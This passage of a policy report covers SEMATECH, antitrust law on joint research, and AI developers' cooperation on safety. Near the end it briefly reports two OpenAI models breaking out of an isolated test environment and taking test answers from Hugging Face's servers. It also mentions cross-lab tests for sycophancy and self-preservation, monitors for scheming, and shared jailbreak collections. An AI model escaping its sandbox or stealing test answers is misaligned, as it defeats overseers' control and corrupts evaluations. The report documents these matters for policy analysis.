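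This method gets closer than company accounts to what SEMATECH did, but finished projects are not a fair sample. They exclude work that had yet to pay off and over-represent short, practical projects, which finish sooner. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, which uses SEMATECH as an example for another industry, reports that about 80% of SEMATECH's research money went to projects like these, meant to produce usable results within one to three years.

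A good return for members also may not be a good return for the country, because the members paid only half the cost. Suppose a project costs $10 million and saves its members $4 million a year for four years. The return is about 22% a year on the full cost, but about 71% on the members' $5 million. But the members' return leaves out any gains to other companies and their customers.

John Horrigan looked for signs of those wider gains in share prices. In a 1996 doctoral dissertation, which Flamm and Wang summarise, he carried out an event study, comparing how companies' shares moved after SEMATECH announced technical progress with how they would normally have moved. The shares of members that both made and used chips, such as IBM, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T, rose strongly. Those of members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, Texas Instruments and Advanced Micro Devices, hardly reacted. He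 also found some evidence that companies outside SEMATECH gained a little.

This pattern makes economic sense because when competing chipmakers all cut their costs, they have to pass much of the saving on to their customers, and computer makers are among the largest. It would mean that a good part of SEMATECH's benefit went to chip buyers, which is a better argument for public money than higher profits at Intel would be.

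Still, chip manufacturing research was a small part of what determined IBM's value, so a strong reaction in its share price is a little surprising. Horrigan's result is also hard to reconcile with the large profit gains that Irwin and Klenow found at companies that mainly sold chips. Irwin and Klenow's sample included none of the chip-using members that Horrigan found to have gained most, so a study of those members' spending might have had different results.

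### Paying without the subsidy

Flamm and Wang are certain only that many members found SEMATECH worth the money, since those members kept paying after the federal match ended in 1996. Members' combined contributions even rose, although SEMATECH's total budget shrank and some of the money now came from foreign companies.

SEMATECH's ability to keep its members is also better evidence for the sharing hypothesis than the spending estimates are. Irwin and Klenow reasoned that if SEMATECH existed to make companies pay for research that mostly helped others, it could keep its members only with both the subsidy and exclusive rights to new equipment. Most members stayed after the exclusive rights ended in 1991 and the subsidy ended in 1996, so they must have been benefiting from membership themselves.

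By then, however, the members were paying for a different programme. The three companies that liked the new direction least had already left, and the move to larger wafers had given the rest a new reason to cooperate. They also had a factory, a trained staff and working relationships that the government had helped pay for. Their decision to stay shows that the SEMATECH of the late 1990s was worth its dues to them, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the first eight years were worth the cost to the public, or whether the companies could have started without help.

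Moore told the National Research Council that essentially no new American companies had joined SEMATECH, although the number of chip companies had grown rapidly, and he counted this among its disappointments. Some of the new chip companies designed chips without making them, and others may have found that they could get the better machines without paying dues.

Mowery thought the federal money mattered most at the beginning, when it raised expectations and may have persuaded companies to commit. He asked whether it needed to continue for eight or nine years. A shorter grant or a long-term loan might have been enough, but nobody had shown which kind of public funding works best.

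## Antitrust law and joint research by competitors

Besides paying for consortia, Congress lowered the legal risk of joining one. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a customer or competitor who proves a loss from such an agreement can normally collect three times the amount. Courts treat some agreements, such as those that fix prices or divide up customers, as automatically illegal (illegal per se). They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A joint laboratory would probably have come under the rule of reason even before Congress acted, but companies could not be sure, and a mistake would have been expensive.

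### What the 1984 Act protects

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in October 1984. In 1993 it extended the law to joint production, and in 2004 to organisations that write technical standards. As amended, the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* requires courts to judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason. Judges may count worldwide capacity when they decide how large a market is, so an American chipmaker could point to its Japanese competitors' factories. The protected work ranges from theoretical analysis to building and testing prototypes. Members may also share a laboratory and patent and license what they find.

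This protection is automatic, but a venture that also wants to limit its damages must notify the government. *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, from the Department of Justice, describes the procedure. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, the venture sends a letter to the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the enforcement of antitrust law, naming its members and describing its nature and objectives. The department then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, normally within 30 days. The notice lists the members but describes the research only in general terms, and the rest of the filing stays confidential. The venture must report later changes in its membership or purpose within 90 days. The 2015 notice of SEMATECH's last departures resulted from such a filing.

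Once the notice is published, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual damages, with interest and legal costs. If a court found that a venture had cost its customers $100 million, the members would owe that sum plus interest instead of $300 million. The limit also applies to suits under state antitrust laws. A venture that wins can recover its legal fees only if the suit was baseless or the plaintiff acted in bad faith.

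Filing does not bring approval, and the government can still sue to stop the venture. Officials read each notification partly to see whether it reveals anything worth investigating, according to *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's staff manual. They publish the notice whether or not they open an inquiry. The limit on damages covers only conduct within the scope of the filing, so a venture gains little by being vague about its plans.

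### What the Act leaves out

Companies in a joint research venture lose the Act's protection if they:

- exchange information about prices, costs, sales, profits or marketing that the research does not reasonably require;
- divide a market among themselves;
- restrict what members make or sell outside the venture;
- restrict members' own research, or force them to share inventions they made elsewhere, unless this is reasonably necessary to protect confidential information or the venture's results.

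Ordinary antitrust law applies to these activities, without the guarantee of the rule of reason or the limit on damages. Courts would condemn outright an agreement to divide a market, but they might allow an exchange of cost information after weighing its effects.

The last exclusion addresses a danger predicted by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model: when spillovers are small, firms that coordinate their research do less of it than firms that don't. The Act allows members to set a small joint budget, but it does not protect an agreement to cut back their private research.

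In a section of the 1993 law available on GovInfo, Congress said it wanted to promote innovation, facilitate trade and make the United States more competitive in world markets. It was thinking of companies that might do too little research because they were afraid to do it together. It did not consider a group of companies that wanted to slow down for the public's sake.

### Pollution controls and the 1969 settlement

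The Justice Department had by then brought a case alleging that competitors used joint research to hold their industry back. According to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, car exhaust caused about 60% of American air pollution in the 1960s, and the federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on devices to reduce it. In January 1969 the department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had worked together to delay such devices as far back as 1953.

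In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970), the government alleged that automakers had conspired to stop competing over pollution-control equipment at every stage from research to installation, and to stop competing to buy patents on it from outsiders.

Under an agreement of July 1955, the companies licensed their patents on this equipment to one another. Sharing patents can weaken each company's incentive to invent. A company with a better device could not expect to sell more cars by introducing it first, and regulators might then require the device on every car. If each company also set its own research spending, the agreement was close to the one that Kamien, Muller and Zang ranked worst, in which firms share all their results but fund their research separately.

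The evidence never came to trial. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone. After eight months of negotiation, the companies accepted a consent decree, which is a settlement with the force of a court order, but admitted nothing. The court approved the decree in October 1969. Los Angeles County, New York State and several others asked to join the case, mostly because a judgment or an admission would have helped them sue for triple damages. The court refused, but kept the grand jury's evidence available to anyone who could show good cause. In the private litigation that followed, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, no one disputed that the decree had effectively ended the conduct.

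The case therefore does not prove that the carmakers delayed anything, and some of their joint work was real. An appendix to a later version of the decree, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), lists well over a hundred technical reports that the companies prepared or exchanged in the late 1960s. Ford wrote about ceramic exhaust reactors, Toyota about catalytic converters, and General Motors about a converter that ran on unleaded fuel. Catalytic converters became the standard solution a few years later. The reports do not clear the companies either, because a committee can do useful research and still agree to delay using it.

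The original decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators. In August 1981 the Justice Department and the companies agreed not to renew it. Judge Jesse Curtis set that agreement aside in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.* (1981). The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had objected that the department skipped the legal procedure for changing a decree, which includes explaining the change and inviting public comment.

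The looser 1982 version allowed the companies to do joint research on pollution devices as long as the research was otherwise lawful. They could not agree to delay installing a device, to restrain each other's decisions about installation dates, or to withhold their individual views from regulators. They also had to send the department a copy of certain agreements, such as any that restricted publicity about the research. The 1982 version expired in November 1987, almost six years before three of the four companies joined PNGV.

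### Emission-cleaning systems and the 2021 decision

In the European case, the companies admitted what they had done. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue makes the exhaust cleaner but empties the AdBlue tank sooner. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss the technology. In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that between 2009 and 2014 the companies had agreed on tank sizes and the distance a car should travel between refills, and had reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue a car would use on average. Each company could be confident that the others would not clean their exhaust better than the law required, although the technology made this possible.

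A car that has to travel 16,000 kilometres between refills can use one litre of AdBlue per 1,000 kilometres with a 16-litre tank, or one and a half litres with a 24-litre tank. An agreement on tank size therefore limits how clean the cars will be, even though it can look like an ordinary technical standard.

The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the arrangement. The Commission had never before punished a cartel purely for restricting technical development, with no price fixing or market division, so it reduced the fines. It also told the companies that some of their cooperation had been acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the tank, quality standards for the fluid and joint development of software to control the dose. All three made the system easier to build or use without limiting how well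 a company could make it work.

The European case is the better evidence of the two that joint technical work can turn into a way of avoiding effort, because it ended in admissions and a formal finding. Companies in both cases were accused of holding back a technology that protected the public, whereas AI developers face almost the opposite complaint, that they are holding back their products to protect the public.

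### Joint research and agreements on pace

In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on how far AI companies could coordinate on safety (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Late that year the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which left the companies with less guidance than before.

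Felstead suggests that developers could test each other's models, report accidents and near misses to one another, pool computing power for safety work, write common standards, or agree to pause development if a model crossed some threshold of danger. Most of these are joint research or close to it, and a consortium could arrange many of them under the 1984 Act, much as SEMATECH's members did with their research. But an agreed pause would limit what each company does in its own laboratories and what it sells, and the Act does not cover such limits.

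The chip industry's roadmaps set dates for new machines but left each chipmaker free to move faster if it could. If the chipmakers had agreed not to introduce narrower circuit lines before the roadmap date, they would have been restraining competition in the product itself.

Supporters of coordination accept that the law treats such promises harshly. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of distillation, in which one developer trains its model on answers from another developer's model. Chinese developers have used this method to copy American models. An American company could make copying harder by releasing a new model only to trusted customers at first, but that would achieve little if a competitor released an equally good model to everyone. The companies would have to restrict access together, and a court might see this as an agreement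 to limit output, which can be illegal per se.

### The waiver request and the lawsuit

The dispute became public in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that he asked the US government to mediate between the companies or grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

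Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This sequence comes from *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Altman and Amodei may have disagreed less than it seems. If Altman meant joint safety research, he had good legal grounds for not waiting. Amodei's essay was about slowing down, and an agreement to do that would have been much riskier legally.

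On 18 September four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they seek triple damages and an injunction.

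The plaintiffs' case rests on executives' public statements and press reports. They have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and they do not argue that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the responses to it as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

The plaintiffs will find it hard to show that there was an agreement. Companies that separately reach the same decision have not broken the Sherman Act, even if each is glad to see the others do the same. A public call for everyone to slow down, followed by sympathetic replies, could be an agreement or just a debate. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more because it describes joint work, but joint work on safety tests would not in itself slow anyone's products. The plaintiffs would also have to show what subscribers lost, which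 means estimating how good the models would otherwise have become.

The press had reported no ruling in the case by early December 2026. Even if the suit fails, its use of the waiver request could discourage other companies from asking the government what is allowed.

### The Senate bill

On 23 July 2026, two months before the lawsuit, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to exempt some of this cooperation from antitrust law. Banks's office presented it as a defence against Chinese espionage in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), but the text of the bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), is much broader.

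It lists six kinds of risk: theft or distillation by a hostile country, help with making weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, unauthorised access to models, people losing the ability to oversee or shut down an AI system, and AI improving itself in dangerous ways. AI safety researchers usually treat the last two as their main concerns.

For these risks, the bill would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information and assistance, which the bill defines to include software, hardware, data and personnel, so they could lend each other engineers as SEMATECH's members did. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction, though they would not have to wait for a reply.

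The table compares the bill with the existing Act. Under the Act, courts judge protected ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that have made a filing are liable only for single damages. The bill would give companies a full exemption, but only if they could prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce a listed risk.

| What the developers do | 1984 Act, as amended | Senate bill |
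|---|---|---|
| Develop a test for dangerous behaviour together | Protected | Protected if the test concerns a listed risk |
| Lend each other engineers for the work | Protected | Protected if the work concerns a listed risk |
| Tell each other their prices or costs | Not protected, unless the research reasonably requires it | Not protected |
| Agree to hold back new models until they pass the test | Not protected | Protected after notice to the Justice Department |

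The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), makes the bill seem narrower. Its description of what companies could do mentions only sharing threat information and assistance. It mentions coordinated action only to explain that companies would have to give notice of it. A reader could easily miss that the bill would allow competing developers to agree to stop training a model.

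The summary also lists price-fixing, market division and boycotts as conduct that would stay illegal. In the bill, the clause excluding them covers exchanges of information and assistance but not agreed delays. This gap may not matter much, because the requirement of an almost exclusive safety purpose would still exclude a disguised price-fixing scheme. It could matter if a release were restricted to chosen customers, since those left out might well call that a boycott.

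The bill's main safeguard would let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a protected agreement by showing that it was likely to increase the listed risks overall. The government could use this power if developers agreed to do no more safety testing than the law required, as the German carmakers did with exhaust cleaning. It could do so even if the companies had convinced a court of their good intentions. But harm to customers would not be grounds for stopping a delay that qualified for the bill's protection.

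Outsiders would find it hard to object, because the notices would be secret. A venture under the 1984 Act, by contrast, has to let the government publish its members' names and its general field. The Center for Auto Safety could challenge the end of the carmakers' decree in 1981 because it knew the decree was ending. No such group would learn from the Justice Department that AI developers had agreed to delay a model, or why.

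*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a page in the American Institute of Physics's tracker of science legislation, lists only one action on the bill, its introduction in the Senate.

### Whether the law should change

The case for an exemption is mainly about speed and certainty. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that a researcher who discovers a dangerous flaw may need to call a counterpart at another company that day, while the government can take months to advise on whether a plan is lawful. It also argues that the 1984 Act's filing procedure will seldom help, because the procedure assumes a formal contract. The paper appeared after the bill's introduction, and its authors are advocates who had advised the sponsors on the bill through the Law Reform Institute.

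Some testimony supports the claim that antitrust law discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety. Chris Meserole is the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which six large AI companies cooperate on safety. He told Congress that, because of antitrust concerns, members had been cautious in discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it at all. Companies also have other reasons for keeping quiet, as Just Security concedes, and citing the law looks better than admitting to rivalry. SEMATECH's members kept their best manufacturing processes from each other even though the 1984 Act protected joint research on them.

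The objection about formal contracts is also weaker than it seems, because developers could sign one broad research agreement, file it, and then let their engineers talk freely within its scope. This would not help with an agreement on the pace of development, or with companies that had never signed.

The opposing view is that existing law is good enough. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* published antitrust experts' views on how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Some wanted no change. One pointed out that American antitrust policy has long disfavoured exemptions, and another suggested that a standards organisation could deal with safety under the present rules.

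The most common answer was that Congress should not create an exemption, but the agencies should explain how they would apply the law. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct than a statute. The agencies did this for cybersecurity in April 2014, when they announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about legitimate threats. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, so it would not have prevented the *Buist* lawsuit. Congress found the cybersecurity statement insufficient and passed an exemption 20 months later.

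The Chamber's experts disagreed about what the present law is. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another doubted that courts may weigh safety against competition, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The engineers in that case had agreed not to bid against each other on price, and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. AI developers who defended an agreed delay by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. If specialists disagree about this, the companies' uncertainty is probably genuine, at least about agreements on pace.

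Critics suspect the large developers' motives. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, said the calls for coordination looked like a disguised anti-competitive scheme that would let dominant companies write the safety rules for everyone. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

This charge is more convincing for standards than for delays. If three leading developers postpone their next models, a competitor outside the agreement has time to catch up and may win some of their customers. If the same three write a safety standard that only a very large company can afford to meet, and governments or customers require it, smaller firms may be shut out. Mills reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a standards body, and that critics fear it will exclude small companies and developers who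 publish their models openly.

The existing Act protects standards organisations only if they are open, balance the interests involved, decide by consensus and allow appeals. The protection does not extend to participating companies, which can still owe triple damages. It would therefore not cover three developers that wrote a standard in private.

Joint research and agreements on pace therefore need different remedies. The 1984 Act already covers most of the joint research developers might want to do, and official guidance would settle many of the remaining doubts. Agreements on pace have no such protection, and guidance alone could not provide it. An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe, where the Commission has shown that it will punish an agreement to restrict technical development.

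A government could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering the delay itself. The *Buist* plaintiffs stress that no agency compelled the companies to slow down, which implies that their case would be much weaker if one had. One of the Chamber's experts preferred a government order, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives do not lead them to make AI safe. An order would also bind developers that refused to sign an agreement, which would otherwise gain the most from the others' restraint.

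## What AI developers and governments already do together on safety

Competing AI developers already cooperate on safety, but mostly by exchanging information, writing guidelines and funding outside research. None of the main arrangements has them jointly fund and staff a research programme, as SEMATECH's members did. The closest they have come was in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

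| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the work | What it mainly does |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium | Members, mostly in staff time, data and models | NIST | Writes guidelines and develops ways of measuring AI, with some joint research |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI companies | The same companies | Exchanges information and writes guidelines |
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies and four philanthropic donors | An outside manager at first, now the Forum | Funds outsiders |
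| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and foundations | The UK's AI Security Institute and expert reviewers | Funds outsiders |
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests, 2025 | The two companies | The two companies | Joint research, on a small scale |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind talks, 2026 | Not disclosed | The three companies | Not disclosed |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Members, partly in software | Its members | Shares software and plans to exchange incident reports |
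| AI Biosecurity Lab | The UK government in cash, OpenAI and Anthropic in kind | The lab | Will do its own research |

### The US consortium

In November 2023 NIST invited organisations to join a consortium attached to the government's new AI Safety Institute. NIST received more than 600 letters of interest, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The consortium started in February 2024 with over 200 members and grew to more than 280.

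Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract under which a federal laboratory can give an outside partner staff time and facilities but not money. In return, members offer expertise, products, data or models. VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* reported that they also agreed to pay $1,000 a year. Fees from 280 members would total $280,000, less than a third of what the smallest SEMATECH member owed. Members therefore mainly contribute their employees' time, which is much harder to add up.

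NIST promised that the work would be open, and each member decides how much effort to put in. Kamien, Muller and Zang ranked this combination of full sharing and voluntary contributions worst for research. Their prediction may be too pessimistic for a body that writes guidelines, because a company that expects customers or regulators to adopt a test has a good reason to help write it.

NIST sets the consortium's agenda and has changed it considerably. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, but the consortium kept "safety" in its name for almost another year, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and announced that it would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, which includes promoting American AI. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting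 the changes, so members who disliked the new direction could leave by not signing.

The new consortium has six task groups. They will draft standards for testing AI systems, design templates for documenting models and data, build tools for assessing risks, and list the gaps in evaluation science. One group will work with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, on weaknesses of language models, such as leaking sensitive information. Another, on chemical and biological security, revives a group from the original consortium.

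The work seems to have largely lapsed in the meantime. In its *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August. Foreign organisations may apply, which they could not do at SEMATECH in its early years. But members' agreements must name every employee who takes part, even informally, and a new person cannot start until NIST returns a signed amendment. SEMATECH was also careful about whom it accepted, but its assignees stayed for months or years. The same care is a heavy burden for a company that only wants to lend an expert for an afternoon.

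The amended agreement also limits members to a set statement when they describe the consortium in public, and NIST asks them to submit opinion articles for clearance. Much of what is known about SEMATECH comes from members that were willing to say what had disappointed them. Outsiders will find it harder to learn whether the AI consortium is useful to its members.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is much smaller and belongs to the developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. Meserole (2026) named the same six members in testimony to Congress in June.

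The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* explains that members fund the Forum through fees and oversee it through a board of their own representatives. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its income as $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in 2025. The 2025 income averages $500,000 per member, half of SEMATECH's minimum dues before allowing for inflation. At least four of the six board members work in policy or public affairs, which makes sense for an organisation that writes guidelines but would be odd for one that ran a laboratory.

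To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models and has a record of taking safety seriously. According to its *Membership* page, the Forum has also asked for processes that could delay or stop a model's release, and for at least three years of financial support. This commitment gives the other members some protection against a sudden departure, as SEMATECH's two-year notice requirement did.

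The safety requirement is harder to assess. Members have good reason to keep out a careless company, which could leak a dangerous discovery, but the requirement also excludes the developers whose safety practices most need improving. SpaceXAI, one of the four companies in the *Buist* lawsuit, is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer.

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

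- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules;
- threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models;
- signs that a model could help cause large-scale harm, for instance by assisting with a biological weapon or acting without human control.

Sharing is voluntary. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

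According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The update does not give numbers, so it is unclear how often this happens. It is also the Forum's account of its own work.

SEMATECH's experience suggests that rivals will share things like these. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's, and keeping it secret doesn't help any company sell more. A serious accident at one developer could also bring public anger and new rules for all of them. A company has less reason to share a training method that makes its model both safer and more useful, because it can keep the advantage for itself. Such a method is closer to AT&T's chipmaking process and does not fall clearly into any of the three categories.

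Most of the Forum's published work is guidelines. Its staff and members' experts have written reports on how to test models for dangerous abilities, when to add safeguards, and how to use outside assessors. For biological risks, they proposed making some test results public, sharing others only with trusted experts, and keeping the rest inside the company. Deciding which results belong in each group is much the same problem as deciding what is pre-competitive, except that disclosure could help terrorists as well as competitors.

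The Forum has also used the sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and computer security requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. This is the closest it has come to joint research. In the same update, the Forum said it planned to try sharing information with frontier developers that are not members.

### Grants to outside researchers

AI developers have found it easier to pool money than to put their researchers in a shared laboratory. The chip industry similarly created a common research fund, the Semiconductor Research Corporation, before it created a shared laboratory, SEMATECH.

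The AI Safety Fund dates from late 2023 and is worth $12 million. The Forum's four founders contributed, along with Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and over $5.2 million to 11 in its second, which the Forum announced in December 2025. The two rounds total less than 5% of what SEMATECH planned to spend in a year.

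One grant helped the non-profit SecureBio produce a 322-question test on practical problems in virology laboratories. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test, which measures whether a model could help somebody carry out dangerous work with viruses. In the second round, Apollo Research received money to develop monitors for scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own aims while hiding them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the other projects, which range from automated attacks on biosecurity safeguards to oversight of groups of AI agents.

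The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over. AI companies now oversee, through the Forum's board, a fund that pays for independent tests of the kind of product they make. There is no sign that they have misused this position, but an outside manager gave better protection against misuse.

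The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a larger programme called the Alignment Project. It funds research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend and to remain under human control. The project began in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The other listed backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Canadian and Australian government bodies, and several foundations, but not Google.

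The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so a shortage of willing researchers was evidently not the main constraint. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. It funded 60 of them, at an average of about £450,000 each.

Some of the projects are far from any product. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to AI, including the question of what a system should remember or forget. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part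 proposes hypotheses and another checks them in ordinary language that people can follow.

Since the Forum took over the AI Safety Fund, it has reserved the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems, while a government institute has chosen mathematics and economic theory. This contrast fits Mowery's finding that industry-led consortia prefer short-term work, but the reason may simply be that the fund has too little money left to start many ambitious projects.

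Paying outside researchers avoids the problem that troubled SEMATECH's factory, since no company has to show a competitor how it works. The drawback is that outsiders usually know less about the most advanced models than the people who build them. The Alignment Project can offer computing power and credits for using commercial models, but credits generally let a researcher query a model, not examine its inner workings.

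The money is not guaranteed to continue, either. In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round, and the AI Security Institute expected to take applications in the summer. The institute now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, according to its page *The Alignment Project*, but it expects to offer other academic grants.

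### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* (Crouse, 2025) reported that OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company ran its own tests and wrote its own account, so they did not need a shared budget or organisation.

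PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery of users, willingness to help with harmful requests, attempts at self-preservation, and abilities that could undermine safety testing. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were on the whole at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sometimes behaved in worrying ways, especially when asked to help with misuse. Because Anthropic had a commercial reason to find fault with its competitor, its praise for o3 and o4-mini is more believable than its criticism of the other two.

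OpenAI and Anthropic both found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. The finding is better supported because both companies' tests produced it.

This was joint research in a modest sense, because each company learned something about its models that it might have missed. But it differed greatly from SEMATECH's work. The companies tested models that customers were already using, and they did not develop a common test that others could adopt, as SEMATECH did for factory machines. The exercise showed that competitors can examine each other's products and publish unwelcome results without falling out.

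Governments test models too, but usually with one developer at a time, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does in the United States. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had completed a voluntary framework for such testing. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not released the document or said when companies would start using it. In Britain, the AI Security Institute has a memorandum with Google DeepMind for joint research. Such agreements give a government access to a company's knowledge but do not pass it on to the company's competitors.

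### The September 2026 talks

OpenAI's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind could develop into something larger. OpenAI's Chris Lehane compared it to airlines' cooperation on safety, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately comment. The comparison suggests an exchange of information more than a laboratory, since airlines are best known for sharing reports of accidents and near misses.

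Reports of Lehane's briefing gave no indication of a shared budget, a research programme or staff exchanges. All three companies already belonged to the Forum, where they could exchange information about dangers. They may have wanted separate talks to discuss something outside the Forum's narrow agreement, or to move faster than six members could. The planned standards body that Mills reported would be another way to write guidelines and would not in itself involve research.

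### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, launched the year's largest new alliance, the Open Secure AI Alliance, on 27 July 2026 with IBM, Cisco, Hugging Face and other companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. The alliance aims to give people who defend computer systems open AI tools that they can control, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026).

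An attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, had shown why this might matter. The company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model. OpenAI then disclosed on 21 July that two of its own models had carried out the attack. They had broken out of an isolated test environment and taken test answers from Hugging Face's servers.

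A week after its launch, the Open Secure AI Alliance had more than 120 members, among them Visa, BlackRock and Intel. It proposed a confidential exchange where organisations could report security incidents, misbehaviour by AI agents and near misses. The alliance would look for recurring failures, warn those affected and recommend improvements. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes the plan, which was then open for comment.

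Members have also contributed software. Microsoft contributed a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems, and Amazon contributed a language for specifying what a program is allowed to do. Sharing finished work is useful but does not require the companies to do research together.

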